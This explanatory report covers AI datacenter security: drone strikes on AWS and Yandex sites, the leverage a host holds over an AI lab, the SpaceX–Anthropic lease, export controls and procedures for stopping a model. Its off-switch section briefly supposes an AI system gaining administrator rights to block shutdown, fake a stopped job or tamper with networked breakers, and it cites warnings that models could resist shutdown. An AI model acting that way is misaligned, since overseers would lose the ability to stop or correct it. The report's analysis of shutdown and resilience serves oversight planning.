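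The SL5 Task Force therefore separates preparing for SL5 from operating under it. It wants labs to have suitable buildings, chips and vetting systems by 2028 or 2029, then be able to switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until a lab switches, its researchers could keep working much as they do now. This timeline may still be too late, since IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, without a change of course, AI will likely automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

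Building early is also risky because the standard is unfinished. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much shielding racks need or whether an enclave needs its own building, so a company could spend heavily on the wrong design. A company would do better to start with features that are cheap to plan for and hard to add later, such as room for entry traps and shielded walls, and to ask chip makers now for better protection. The most restrictive working rules can wait until a lab has a model that needs them.

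## Attacks on datacenters and what survives them

Keeping many copies of a model's weights makes theft easier, but it also lets the model survive the loss of a building. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenters in the Gulf. According to The Stack, this was apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscaler's datacenter.

### The first two days

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Israel and Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a cloud region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain.

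At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" hit a datacenter in one of the UAE region's three availability zones and started a fire. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, says the fire department shut off the main power and the backup generators. AWS told customers to use the other two zones.

About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone lost power. At almost the same time, AWS began investigating errors at a zone in Bahrain, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS took a day and a half to confirm the cause. Drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly, and another had landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

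*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the UAE strikes as simultaneous, but they were 17 hours apart. The gap made things worse for some customers, because anyone who followed AWS's first advice could have moved into the zone that failed next.

The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Machines already running in the third UAE zone kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones anywhere in the region. Many attempts to store or retrieve files failed. The web console that customers use to manage their machines also failed, which made it harder to leave the region. Christian lists outages at three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app.

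AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions and send their traffic there. Several of the affected apps soon recovered. The business publication EnterpriseAM got its website back by moving to another AWS region and restoring missing data by hand from its office systems. But Christian notes that many banks, hospitals and government agencies couldn't legally move their data abroad, so they had to wait.

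### From hours to months

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A strike disables one UAE zone, and AWS expects recovery to take hours |
| 2 March | A second UAE zone and one in Bahrain fail, and AWS now expects at least a day |
| 23 March | Amazon says drone activity has disrupted the Bahrain region |
| 1 April | Iran strikes an Amazon facility in Bahrain |
| 30 April | Amazon expects the UAE recovery to take several months |
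| July | Iran claims to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain datacenter |
| 15 September | AWS says some data in both countries is permanently lost |

The evidence for the April strike is fairly good. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at an unnamed company, and a source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). AWS later said it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle datacenter in Dubai, but bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) cites only their own statement.

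AWS didn't confirm the July claim on its status page, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The region had already been offline for about three months, so another hit would have changed little for customers.

In September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that most customers had moved by then. AWS was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones, including the one that had worked normally in early March. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

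Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a 1 GW AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site's supposed location, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack. Construction has continued, and the first 200 MW should be ready by the end of 2026.

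### Why three zones weren't enough

AWS's main storage service can survive the total loss of one zone. It kept working normally after the first UAE strike and began to fail after the second. The design depends on zones failing separately, as they usually do in a fire or power cut.

Suppose each of three zones has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two have one is:

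- 3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000003, or about once in 330,000 years

Now add a 1% chance each year of a war in which each zone has a 50% chance of taking a disabling hit:

- Chance of losing at least two zones in a war: 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5
- Chance in any year: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or once in 200 years

The war makes a joint failure more than 1,600 times as likely. A copy on another continent, with its own 1-in-1,000 chance of loss, would cut the chance of losing everything in a war to about five in a million per year.

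*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that AWS's zones are all within 100 km of each other. That is close enough to keep live copies of a database synchronized, but a drone that can fly across the Gulf can reach one zone almost as easily as another.

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, made a similar assumption. It regularly practised shutting down one datacenter and moving the work to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. But Ukrainian drones hit three of its five or six main datacenters between 8 and 11 October 2026, after Russia had struck datacenters in Ukraine. The outages affected banks, shops, taxis and food delivery across Russia.

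Backups saved most of the data. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that Yandex recovered 97.16% of the affected customer data, and that customers who had turned on its backup tools lost nothing. But customers may temporarily lose access to a backup if it is stored with the company that hosts the original data. *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) reports that the founder of a dating app told Reuters he couldn't access his backup in Yandex's cloud. Yandex now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines.

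### What an attack on an AI campus would destroy

A successful attack could destroy the chips, the building and the power equipment, and would stop any service running there. A training run would have to resume from its last surviving checkpoint, and if every checkpoint was stored on-site, the lab could lose months of work. The code, the training data and the weights of finished models would survive if the lab had copies elsewhere.

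A lab can fairly easily send checkpoints to another site. A full checkpoint for a model with five trillion weights might take up 80 terabytes, because it includes extra numbers that training needs. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 1.8 hours. A lab that sent one every six hours would lose at most about eight hours of training in an attack, though it would have to protect each extra copy from theft.

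To eliminate a model, an attacker would have to find and destroy every copy, including any on disks in storage. An attacker could therefore greatly delay a lab without depriving it of its existing models.

A lab can move inference to other sites quickly if they already hold the model's weights and have spare capacity. Suppose a lab uses five equal sites, each running at 70% of capacity. If it loses one, the other four can handle all the requests by running at 87.5%. If it loses two, the remaining three can handle only six-sevenths of the requests, unless the lab frees up chips by pausing training or rents more.

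A large training run is harder to move. Colossus 2 has about 1.45 times the computing capacity of Abilene, so a 90-day run that filled Colossus 2 would take about 130 days at Abilene. OpenAI would have to give up Abilene for all that time. Engineers might also have to rewrite and retest much of the software if the run moved to a different type of chip, such as from Amazon's to Nvidia's.

After Ukrainian strikes, Yandex restored most key cloud services within days by moving work to other datacenters, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*. But its three AI supercomputers, all at sites that Ukraine hit, were still offline on 26 October. Yandex said they were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

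Specialists quoted earlier in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought soot had probably damaged the supercomputers and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex has inspected the machines and the specialists had not, but it also has a reason to play down the damage. The strongest evidence that the supercomputers still work would be Yandex training a large model on them again.

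### Sabotage and arson

Outside war zones, most opposition to datacenters has been peaceful, through public meetings, lawsuits and votes. The best-documented plot against a cloud datacenter in the US is from 2021, when the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon site in Virginia. He received ten years in prison.

In January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in Berlin and cut off electricity to about 45,000 households, some for several days. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility in a letter that criticised AI's energy use, among other things. In April someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a datacenter, and left a note opposing datacenters.

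The Berlin fire shows how a saboteur could stop a datacenter without getting past its guards, although neither attack was on one. Power lines and substations are often outside the fence, and replacing a large transformer can take years. Generators would cover a short outage at most sites, but Fairwater Atlanta's GPUs have no generators and would stop immediately.

### Who has to defend a private site

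Operators normally pay for guards, fences and cameras, which are meant for intruders rather than missiles, according to Chan. Air defence is a job for governments. In the US, a private company can't legally jam a drone's signals and would probably break federal law by shooting one down, so it has to call the authorities.

Even a government with modern air defences can't guarantee that it will protect its datacenters. In the first days of the war, Iran attacked the UAE with 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones, according to Emirati figures in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. If the defences had stopped 95% of the drones, at least 27 would still have got through. Commanders also have to choose between protecting datacenters and air bases, airports and homes.

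The Revolutionary Guards said that the datacenters they struck supported enemy military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). Under the laws of war, a site can be a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action. A cloud company that takes on military work may therefore increase the danger to its other customers in the same building.

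Those customers may also have to bear much of the loss. On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war too, and the cost of insuring Gulf projects has risen sharply.

### Spreading out or digging in

The UAE planned a single 5 GW campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. Sources told Reuters in September that the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final decision.

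If 5 GW of capacity were split among ten 500 MW sites, destroying one site would remove a tenth of it. A single 5 GW campus is too large for one drone to destroy, but a hit on a shared substation might shut down a large part of it. Dispersed sites need more substations and guards, though, and air defences have to be spread over more places.

KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* points out that a dispersed system needs more fast links and is harder to use as a single supercomputer. These drawbacks are probably manageable. Sites 300 km apart would have a one-way delay of about 1.5 milliseconds, much less than the delay between Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses.

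The bigger weakness is that Iran can strike anywhere in the UAE. Dispersal would limit the damage from a few successful strikes, but a long campaign could hit one site after another. Only computing capacity abroad would be safe from such a campaign, but the UAE wants a large AI industry at home. Data is easier to protect than computing capacity. Ukraine, for example, keeps more than 15 petabytes of data from over 60 government and other organisations with AWS, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026).

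Nets and jamming equipment are among the cheaper ways to protect a site, while interceptors and underground halls cost far more, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling equipment. Officials may put facilities with very sensitive data inside mountains, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*.

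Burying the chips would protect the most expensive equipment, but a 1 GW site still has to release a gigawatt of heat. Its coolers would normally be above ground, along with at least some of its power lines. An attack on this outdoor equipment would stop the computers without destroying them. Several Russian operators have started by protecting the outdoor equipment, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones*. Spare transformers, pumps and coolers would also shorten an outage, whether an attack or an ordinary accident caused it.

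Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI datacenters in the Gulf even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that hardening is possible but expensive. Stargate UAE should cost about $30 billion, so protection that added 10% to the price would cost $3 billion. The Gulf's advantage is cheap energy and quick access to power, but each extra security cost makes sites in safer countries more competitive.

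Companies are still investing in the Gulf. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new projects there. OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the 5 GW campus, still hadn't signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

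## What a host can see, refuse and switch off

The host, the company that operates the machines, can stop a model far more easily than an attacker with drones can. The AI lab renting the machines is its tenant. The table lists a host's powers from weakest to strongest. The limits shown are typical ones, because most contracts for whole campuses aren't public.

| What the host can do | What usually limits it | What the tenant would notice |
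|---|---|---|
| See bills, power use and traffic volumes | Very little, since the host needs these figures to run the site | Nothing |
| Read logs, stored files or memory | Privacy terms, encryption and confidential computing | Probably nothing, unless it gets a record of each access |
| Suspend accounts | Contract terms on notice and acceptable use | Logins and requests start to fail |
| Cut the network or power | Penalties for breach of contract, and lost rent | Every job stops or becomes unreachable |
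| Keep the machines | The length of the lease, and encryption of the disks | It loses the capacity for good |

### What bills and logs reveal

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025) hired a law firm to investigate because its standard terms forbid that use. Neither Microsoft nor the outside investigators opened the customer's files, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. They reviewed the company's own financial statements, emails and internal documents, as Microsoft (2025) explained that September. This evidence, which included how much storage Israel's defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, supported parts of the Guardian's report.

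A lab's host has similar records of how many chips the lab rents, how much electricity they use and how much data enters and leaves the site. Power use that rises and falls at the same time across thousands of chips would suggest a training run, while demand that follows the working day would suggest inference. The host can't tell from these records what a model is learning or what its users ask.

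Hosts can sometimes see traffic that their customers can't. Written answers that Microsoft (2021) gave Congress after a hearing on a hacking campaign repeat a lawmaker's point that victims may have been unable to see messages between Microsoft's cloud and the attackers' servers, but Microsoft could. A host might similarly notice a theft of model weights as an unexplained flow of data out of the site.

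Logs of users' requests reveal much more. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A host could read such logs if they were stored unencrypted on its machines, or if its own service handled the requests. Contracts normally restrict this, but a tenant would struggle to detect a breach, because copying a log leaves the original unchanged.

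A host can also take its concerns to the government. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who warned US officials about security risks in Anthropic's newest models. The government restricted the models the same week. The headline of The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) attributes the restrictions mainly to Jassy, but Reuters had one unnamed source and described him as one of several people who raised concerns. Amazon may not have learned of the risks by hosting the models, since it could have tested them as any customer could.

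### Suspending an account

Standard cloud contracts normally let the provider suspend an account immediately for a security risk, illegal use or unpaid bills. A lab spending tens of billions of dollars can negotiate for more notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli military on 25 September 2025, seven weeks after the Guardian's report. The effect may have been small. According to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, the military had hundreds of other Microsoft cloud subscriptions. Microsoft wouldn't say how it would stop the unit from moving its work to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities.

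An earlier suspension did much more harm to the customer. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS cut off Parler, a social network popular with the American right, for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler got little more than a day's notice and was offline for about a month. It depended on one host, while the Israeli military had many accounts and its own computers. A federal judge refused to order AWS to take Parler back.

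Automated systems can suspend customers by mistake. In May 2026, an automated sweep by Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that runs other developers' apps (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). Railway says Google was wrong to do it. Apps that Railway ran on other companies' clouds failed too, presumably because they relied on systems Railway kept at Google.

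### Cutting the power and keeping the machines

A host can cut a tenant's power or network without access to the tenant's software. At Abilene, Crusoe runs the power and cooling and Oracle runs the servers, so either company could stop OpenAI's work there, though it would lose income and probably face a lawsuit.

When a lease ends normally, the tenant copies what it needs and erases the disks. If the host locks the tenant out before then, the model weights may stay on the disks, but encryption should keep the host from reading them there. A host that kept the servers running might still be able to copy the weights from memory, unless confidential computing protected them.

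### SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 MW of capacity. SpaceX was already training its own models at Colossus 2. Citing Bloomberg, Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had also struggled with delays and mismatched chips when connecting the older site to its other datacenters.

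Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX, which he runs, kept the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI took actions "that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no such condition in the press release and couldn't tell whether it was in the contract.

The published terms have changed several times. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's first public filing, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares it with the later ones.

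| Date in 2026 | Where the terms appeared | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic's announcement | All of Colossus 1, with no price, length or exit terms |
| By 7 May | Musk on X | SpaceX may take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity |
| 20 May | SpaceX's filing | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk on X | A 180-day lease with 90 days' notice |
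| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | Either side can give 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing | Up to $120.5 billion, with no notice possible until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |

The $1.25 billion a month paid for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, or roughly $3,850 per GPU per month.

The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) assumes the agreement runs its full length. Only a small part of that was certain. The Next Web calculates in *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* that a lease ending after 180 days would bring in at most $7.5 billion.

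Musk's 180 days may have been the shortest possible length of the whole lease, since the prospectus sets three fixed months followed by 90 days' notice, which add up to about 180 days. The Next Web instead took him to mean that the notice period would begin after the 180 days.

The 180 days, counted from the announcement, ended on 2 November, and the lease continued. The companies had already expanded it and delayed the earliest exit. On 10 November, TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* reported that the agreements extended into 2029. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which should be in December. Neither company can leave one agreement before April 2027, or the other before about the end of May, unless they change the terms again.

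### A safety check or a rival's leverage

Musk's statement can be read as a promise to act as a private check on Anthropic. A lab under commercial pressure may be slow to stop its own model, and a government may take months to pass a law. A host already controls the machines and could act sooner.

But SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and three months before the deal Musk called Anthropic "evil". He has not published a definition of harm to humanity, named anyone independent to judge it or offered Anthropic a way to appeal. He also gave a purely commercial reason for taking the computers back. In the late May posts, he wrote that SpaceX might need them if computing became very scarce, though he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

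The published terms seem to give SpaceX leverage over a rival more than a way to act on safety concerns. Ninety days is far too long to wait in an emergency, and SpaceX can end the lease without giving any reason. The full contract could include a faster right to stop Anthropic's models, but SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it didn't have to publish the agreements.

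SpaceX is less likely to use this power because one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided about $5 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find other customers for the computers because AI chips were scarce. That claim was more plausible when the rent was $1.25 billion a month than it is at $3.1 billion. Gene Munster, an investor who spoke to Roytburg, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and said the main risk was that Musk might change his mind.

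### Spreading a model over several hosts

Anthropic reduces its dependence on any one host by renting from at least six. Most of the figures below come from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. InterCapital lists the main chip types.

| Host | Chips | Anthropic's commitment | Owed even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Only until one side ends the agreements |
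| Google | TPUs | $111 billion | Yes |
| Amazon | Trainium | $110 billion | Yes |
| Nscale and Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $86 billion | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $31 billion | Yes |

No host has much more than a quarter of the total, but the contracts run for different lengths. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036:

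- Amazon: $110 billion ÷ 120 months ≈ $0.9 billion a month on average
- SpaceX: about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery

Anthropic may therefore depend more on SpaceX in early 2027 than the totals suggest. But its spending with Amazon probably won't be spread evenly, and the $110 billion is a minimum.

A fast connection can transfer the weights of even a very large model in minutes. Moving a model between two hosts that both use Nvidia GPUs may need only modest software changes.

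Changing chip type takes much more work. Engineers have to rewrite the programs that do the model's main calculations and find a new way to divide the model among the chips, because TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs are connected differently. They also have to test the model's answers again, since small rounding differences or a faulty program can make them worse. In August 2025 some Claude users got garbled answers because of an error that affected only Anthropic's TPU servers. A lab that already uses all three types has done most of this work, but has to repeat some of it for each new model.

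The lab may also have to pay two hosts at once. If Anthropic stopped using Amazon's chips for a year, it could still owe an average of $11 billion for that year, on top of what it paid for replacements. It would also have to find a host with enough spare chips. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic has warned investors its other sites might not be able to make up for the loss of a large one.

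Having several hosts doesn't prevent every failure either. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected by a large Microsoft outage in November. As Railway's case suggests, a lab can have chips at six companies and still lose its service if the software that checks users' accounts or directs their requests runs at only one of them.

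### Stopping a model everywhere

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers rather than try to separate users by nationality. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script to find out when Fable 5 would stop working. These are the main events in US Eastern time:

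- **5:21 pm:** Anthropic receives the order.
- **9:01 pm:** Willison can still use Fable 5.
- **9:26 pm:** AWS posts a notice, copied by Pingoru, that Anthropic has asked it to remove access for all users in all regions.
- **9:59 pm:** Willison's requests start to fail.

The script sent a request about once a minute. One worked just before 9:58 pm and the next failed at 9:59 pm, so the change reached Willison's account in the minute or so between them. Most of the four and a half hours before that probably went on legal advice, decisions and coordination with the cloud companies. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

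Anthropic couldn't cut off all access itself. Amazon had to remove the models from Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. The State of AI reports that Fable 5 also disappeared from Microsoft's Azure Foundry and from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that had built the models into their own software to look for every connection, including alternative model names and programs that switch between models automatically.

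This stopped customers from using the models, but it didn't require anyone to delete the weights. Anthropic was able to restore Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Stopping a model that was itself dangerous would take more steps:

1. The lab and every cloud company that sells the model refuse new requests.
2. The lab stops all running copies, including those that its researchers and AI agents use internally.
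3. The lab and its hosts lock or delete the stored weights, including checkpoints and backups.
4. Someone finds any stolen or forgotten copies and gets the owners of those machines to stop them.

The lab normally knows which jobs are running the model, but it relies on its own software to stop them. A host can stop the machines by force, but it may not know which ones hold the model, so it might have to shut down everything the tenant rents. It also has no control over other hosts' machines. If five of Anthropic's six hosts shut the model down and the sixth didn't, the model could keep running on the sixth host's machines.

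### What a physical off switch adds

Most of these steps depend on computers carrying out their administrators' commands. OpenAI has said that some of its AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026. Anthropic has warned investors that AI models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An AI system that gained administrator rights over a cluster might block a command to stop, or make a running job appear to have ended.

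A technician can open a circuit breaker or unplug a fibre cable without relying on the cluster's software. But the switch has to work by hand. Many breakers, door locks and cooling systems are on a network, and the small controllers engineers use to turn off servers remotely are computers too. An AI system that got into them might interfere with the shutdown.

To cut power to the racks at most sites, staff would have to turn off the grid supply and either disconnect the backup batteries and generators or open the breakers between them and the racks. This would be simpler at Fairwater Atlanta, where the GPUs have no backup batteries or generators.

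Disconnecting the network before cutting the power would usually make sense. It would stop the model from sending data or commands to other sites, and investigators could still examine the machines' memory, which cutting the power erases. But until the power goes off, the model could keep running and damage data or equipment at the site.

A false alarm would be expensive but rarely disastrous, because training could resume from a checkpoint and other sites might have capacity to handle users' requests. The lab and the host would need to agree in advance who could order a shutdown and who would pay for a mistaken one. Staff would also need to practise shutdowns, which they could do during planned maintenance, when some machines have to stop anyway.

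## Which governments have power over a site

A host can read records, refuse service or cut the power, and a government can order it to do any of these. Which governments can give such an order depends on where the building stands, where the operator is incorporated, where the chips came from and where the users are. At a Texas campus serving Americans, the US has power on all four grounds. Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is more complicated because the Emirati company G42 is building it and the US companies OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it.

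| Source of power | What a government can do with it | Who has it at Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the building | Grant or refuse permits and electricity, search the site, seize it | The UAE |
| Nationality of the operator | Order the company to hand over data or drop a customer, even abroad | The US over OpenAI and Oracle, the UAE over G42 |
| Origin of the chips | Require a licence to ship or resell them, and stop future deliveries | The US |
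| Location of the users | Regulate or block the service, and fine the company | Every country with users |

Location matters most in an emergency, because only the local government can send police into the site. Other governments have to rely on threats, such as fines, prosecutions in their own courts or an end to chip deliveries.

Suppose the US ordered Oracle to drop a customer at Stargate UAE and the UAE ordered it to keep serving that customer. Oracle would have to break one country's law. The US could fine Oracle. The UAE could take over the buildings and keep the chips running for a while, but Nvidia would have to stop sending the UAE spare parts and new chips.

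Users' countries have the least power over the building but can still affect what runs there. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers models offered in the EU even if they run elsewhere. Governments sometimes base rules on a person's nationality instead of their location, as the US did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models.

### Chips for the UAE

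The US and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025. American companies were to run most of the new datacenters, which would give the US power over the operators as well as the chips. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

Each sale still needed a US export licence, and these came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, G42's full allowance would use about 70 MW, or 7% of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

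The department said the two companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but didn't publish the details. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called for public standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the licences also limited China's ability to remotely use datacenters in the UAE. By July 2026, only a first batch of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42.

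The Commerce Department then dropped the need for individual licences for approved buyers. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July. These buyers can now import advanced AI chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
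- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Everyone else still needs a licence or has to apply to join the list. The Commerce Department aims to decide on each application within 30 days. Anthropic isn't on the list, so it would have to apply before it could itself import chips into the UAE.

The rule doesn't limit the number of chips. But Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the buyer, the final recipient and every end user must all be on the list. Approved companies still need licences for certain forbidden uses and users, such as weapons programmes.

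### Why G42 has to become American

G42's approval ends in April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or the Commerce Department approves it again. Egan and colleagues give the deadline as 10 April, but the Federal Register text gives it as 6 April in two places. The difference may be because 6 April is 270 days after the rule took effect, while 10 April is 270 days after it was published on 14 July.

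The Commerce Department didn't explain the deadline in the rule, but the US probably wants to regain some of the power it gave up by dropping the licences. It would do so if G42 became a US company, because US companies have to obey US courts and regulators even when they work abroad. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors.

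The rule doesn't define "U.S. company", which matters because a company with a US address could have its managers, engineers and buildings in Abu Dhabi, where the UAE could pressure it directly. American owners and directors would give the US more influence, but not control of the site.

If G42 misses the deadline, it will need a new approval or individual licences for further imports. It would probably keep the chips it already has, because the approval covers deliveries. A company that imported enough chips before April could therefore run a large site for years.

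### The arguments over the deal

The Middle East Institute argues that the US needs computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China. The Gulf has money and energy, and American cloud companies could use sites there to serve Asia and Africa. Selling chips to the Gulf would also keep its AI industry dependent on American technology. If the US refused to sell them, Gulf countries could buy more from Chinese suppliers, though Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

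The Commerce Department also cites the UAE's military partnership with the US and its own export controls. A US export control officer works in the UAE and helps local authorities look for diverted goods.

Just Security argues that the US gave up too much. The security conditions, including the limits on Chinese remote access, applied through the licences, so they ended for approved buyers when the licences did. The US also has less legal authority to protect model weights in the Gulf. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return, and Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably ask for the same treatment.

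The critics also suspect a conflict of interest. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. The purchase may not have influenced the rule, because the US also had strategic reasons to favour the UAE, which had supported the American side in the Iran war.

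The case for selling chips to the Gulf is stronger than the case for dropping the conditions. The Middle East Institute wrote its memo about licensed sales and wanted clearer security rules. The US could have given companies certainty by publishing those rules and approving licences quickly, while keeping the limits on remote access. The July rule is easier to defend for Amazon or Microsoft, which the US can already regulate at home, than for G42 before it becomes American.

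More chips don't guarantee a large AI industry either. Iran's strikes on Gulf datacenters have raised the cost of building there, and Just Security estimates that returns in the UAE are now likely to be lower than in the US.

### Renting a chip is not exporting it

A Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip may still be able to rent one. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to 2,304 banned chips by renting 32 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks in Indonesia. The deal was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

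US export law applies when someone ships an item abroad, sends it on to another country or transfers it within one. The racks went to Indonesia and stayed there. INF Tech sent its data and programs to the chips over a network and got the results back, so no chip crossed China's border.

The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips to certain countries and to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, wherever they operate. An Indonesian-owned company in Indonesia is outside those limits. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), for nearly 20 years the department has not treated cloud computing as an export. It has warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows a Chinese customer will train a model for weapons or military intelligence, but a provider often doesn't know what its customers are training.

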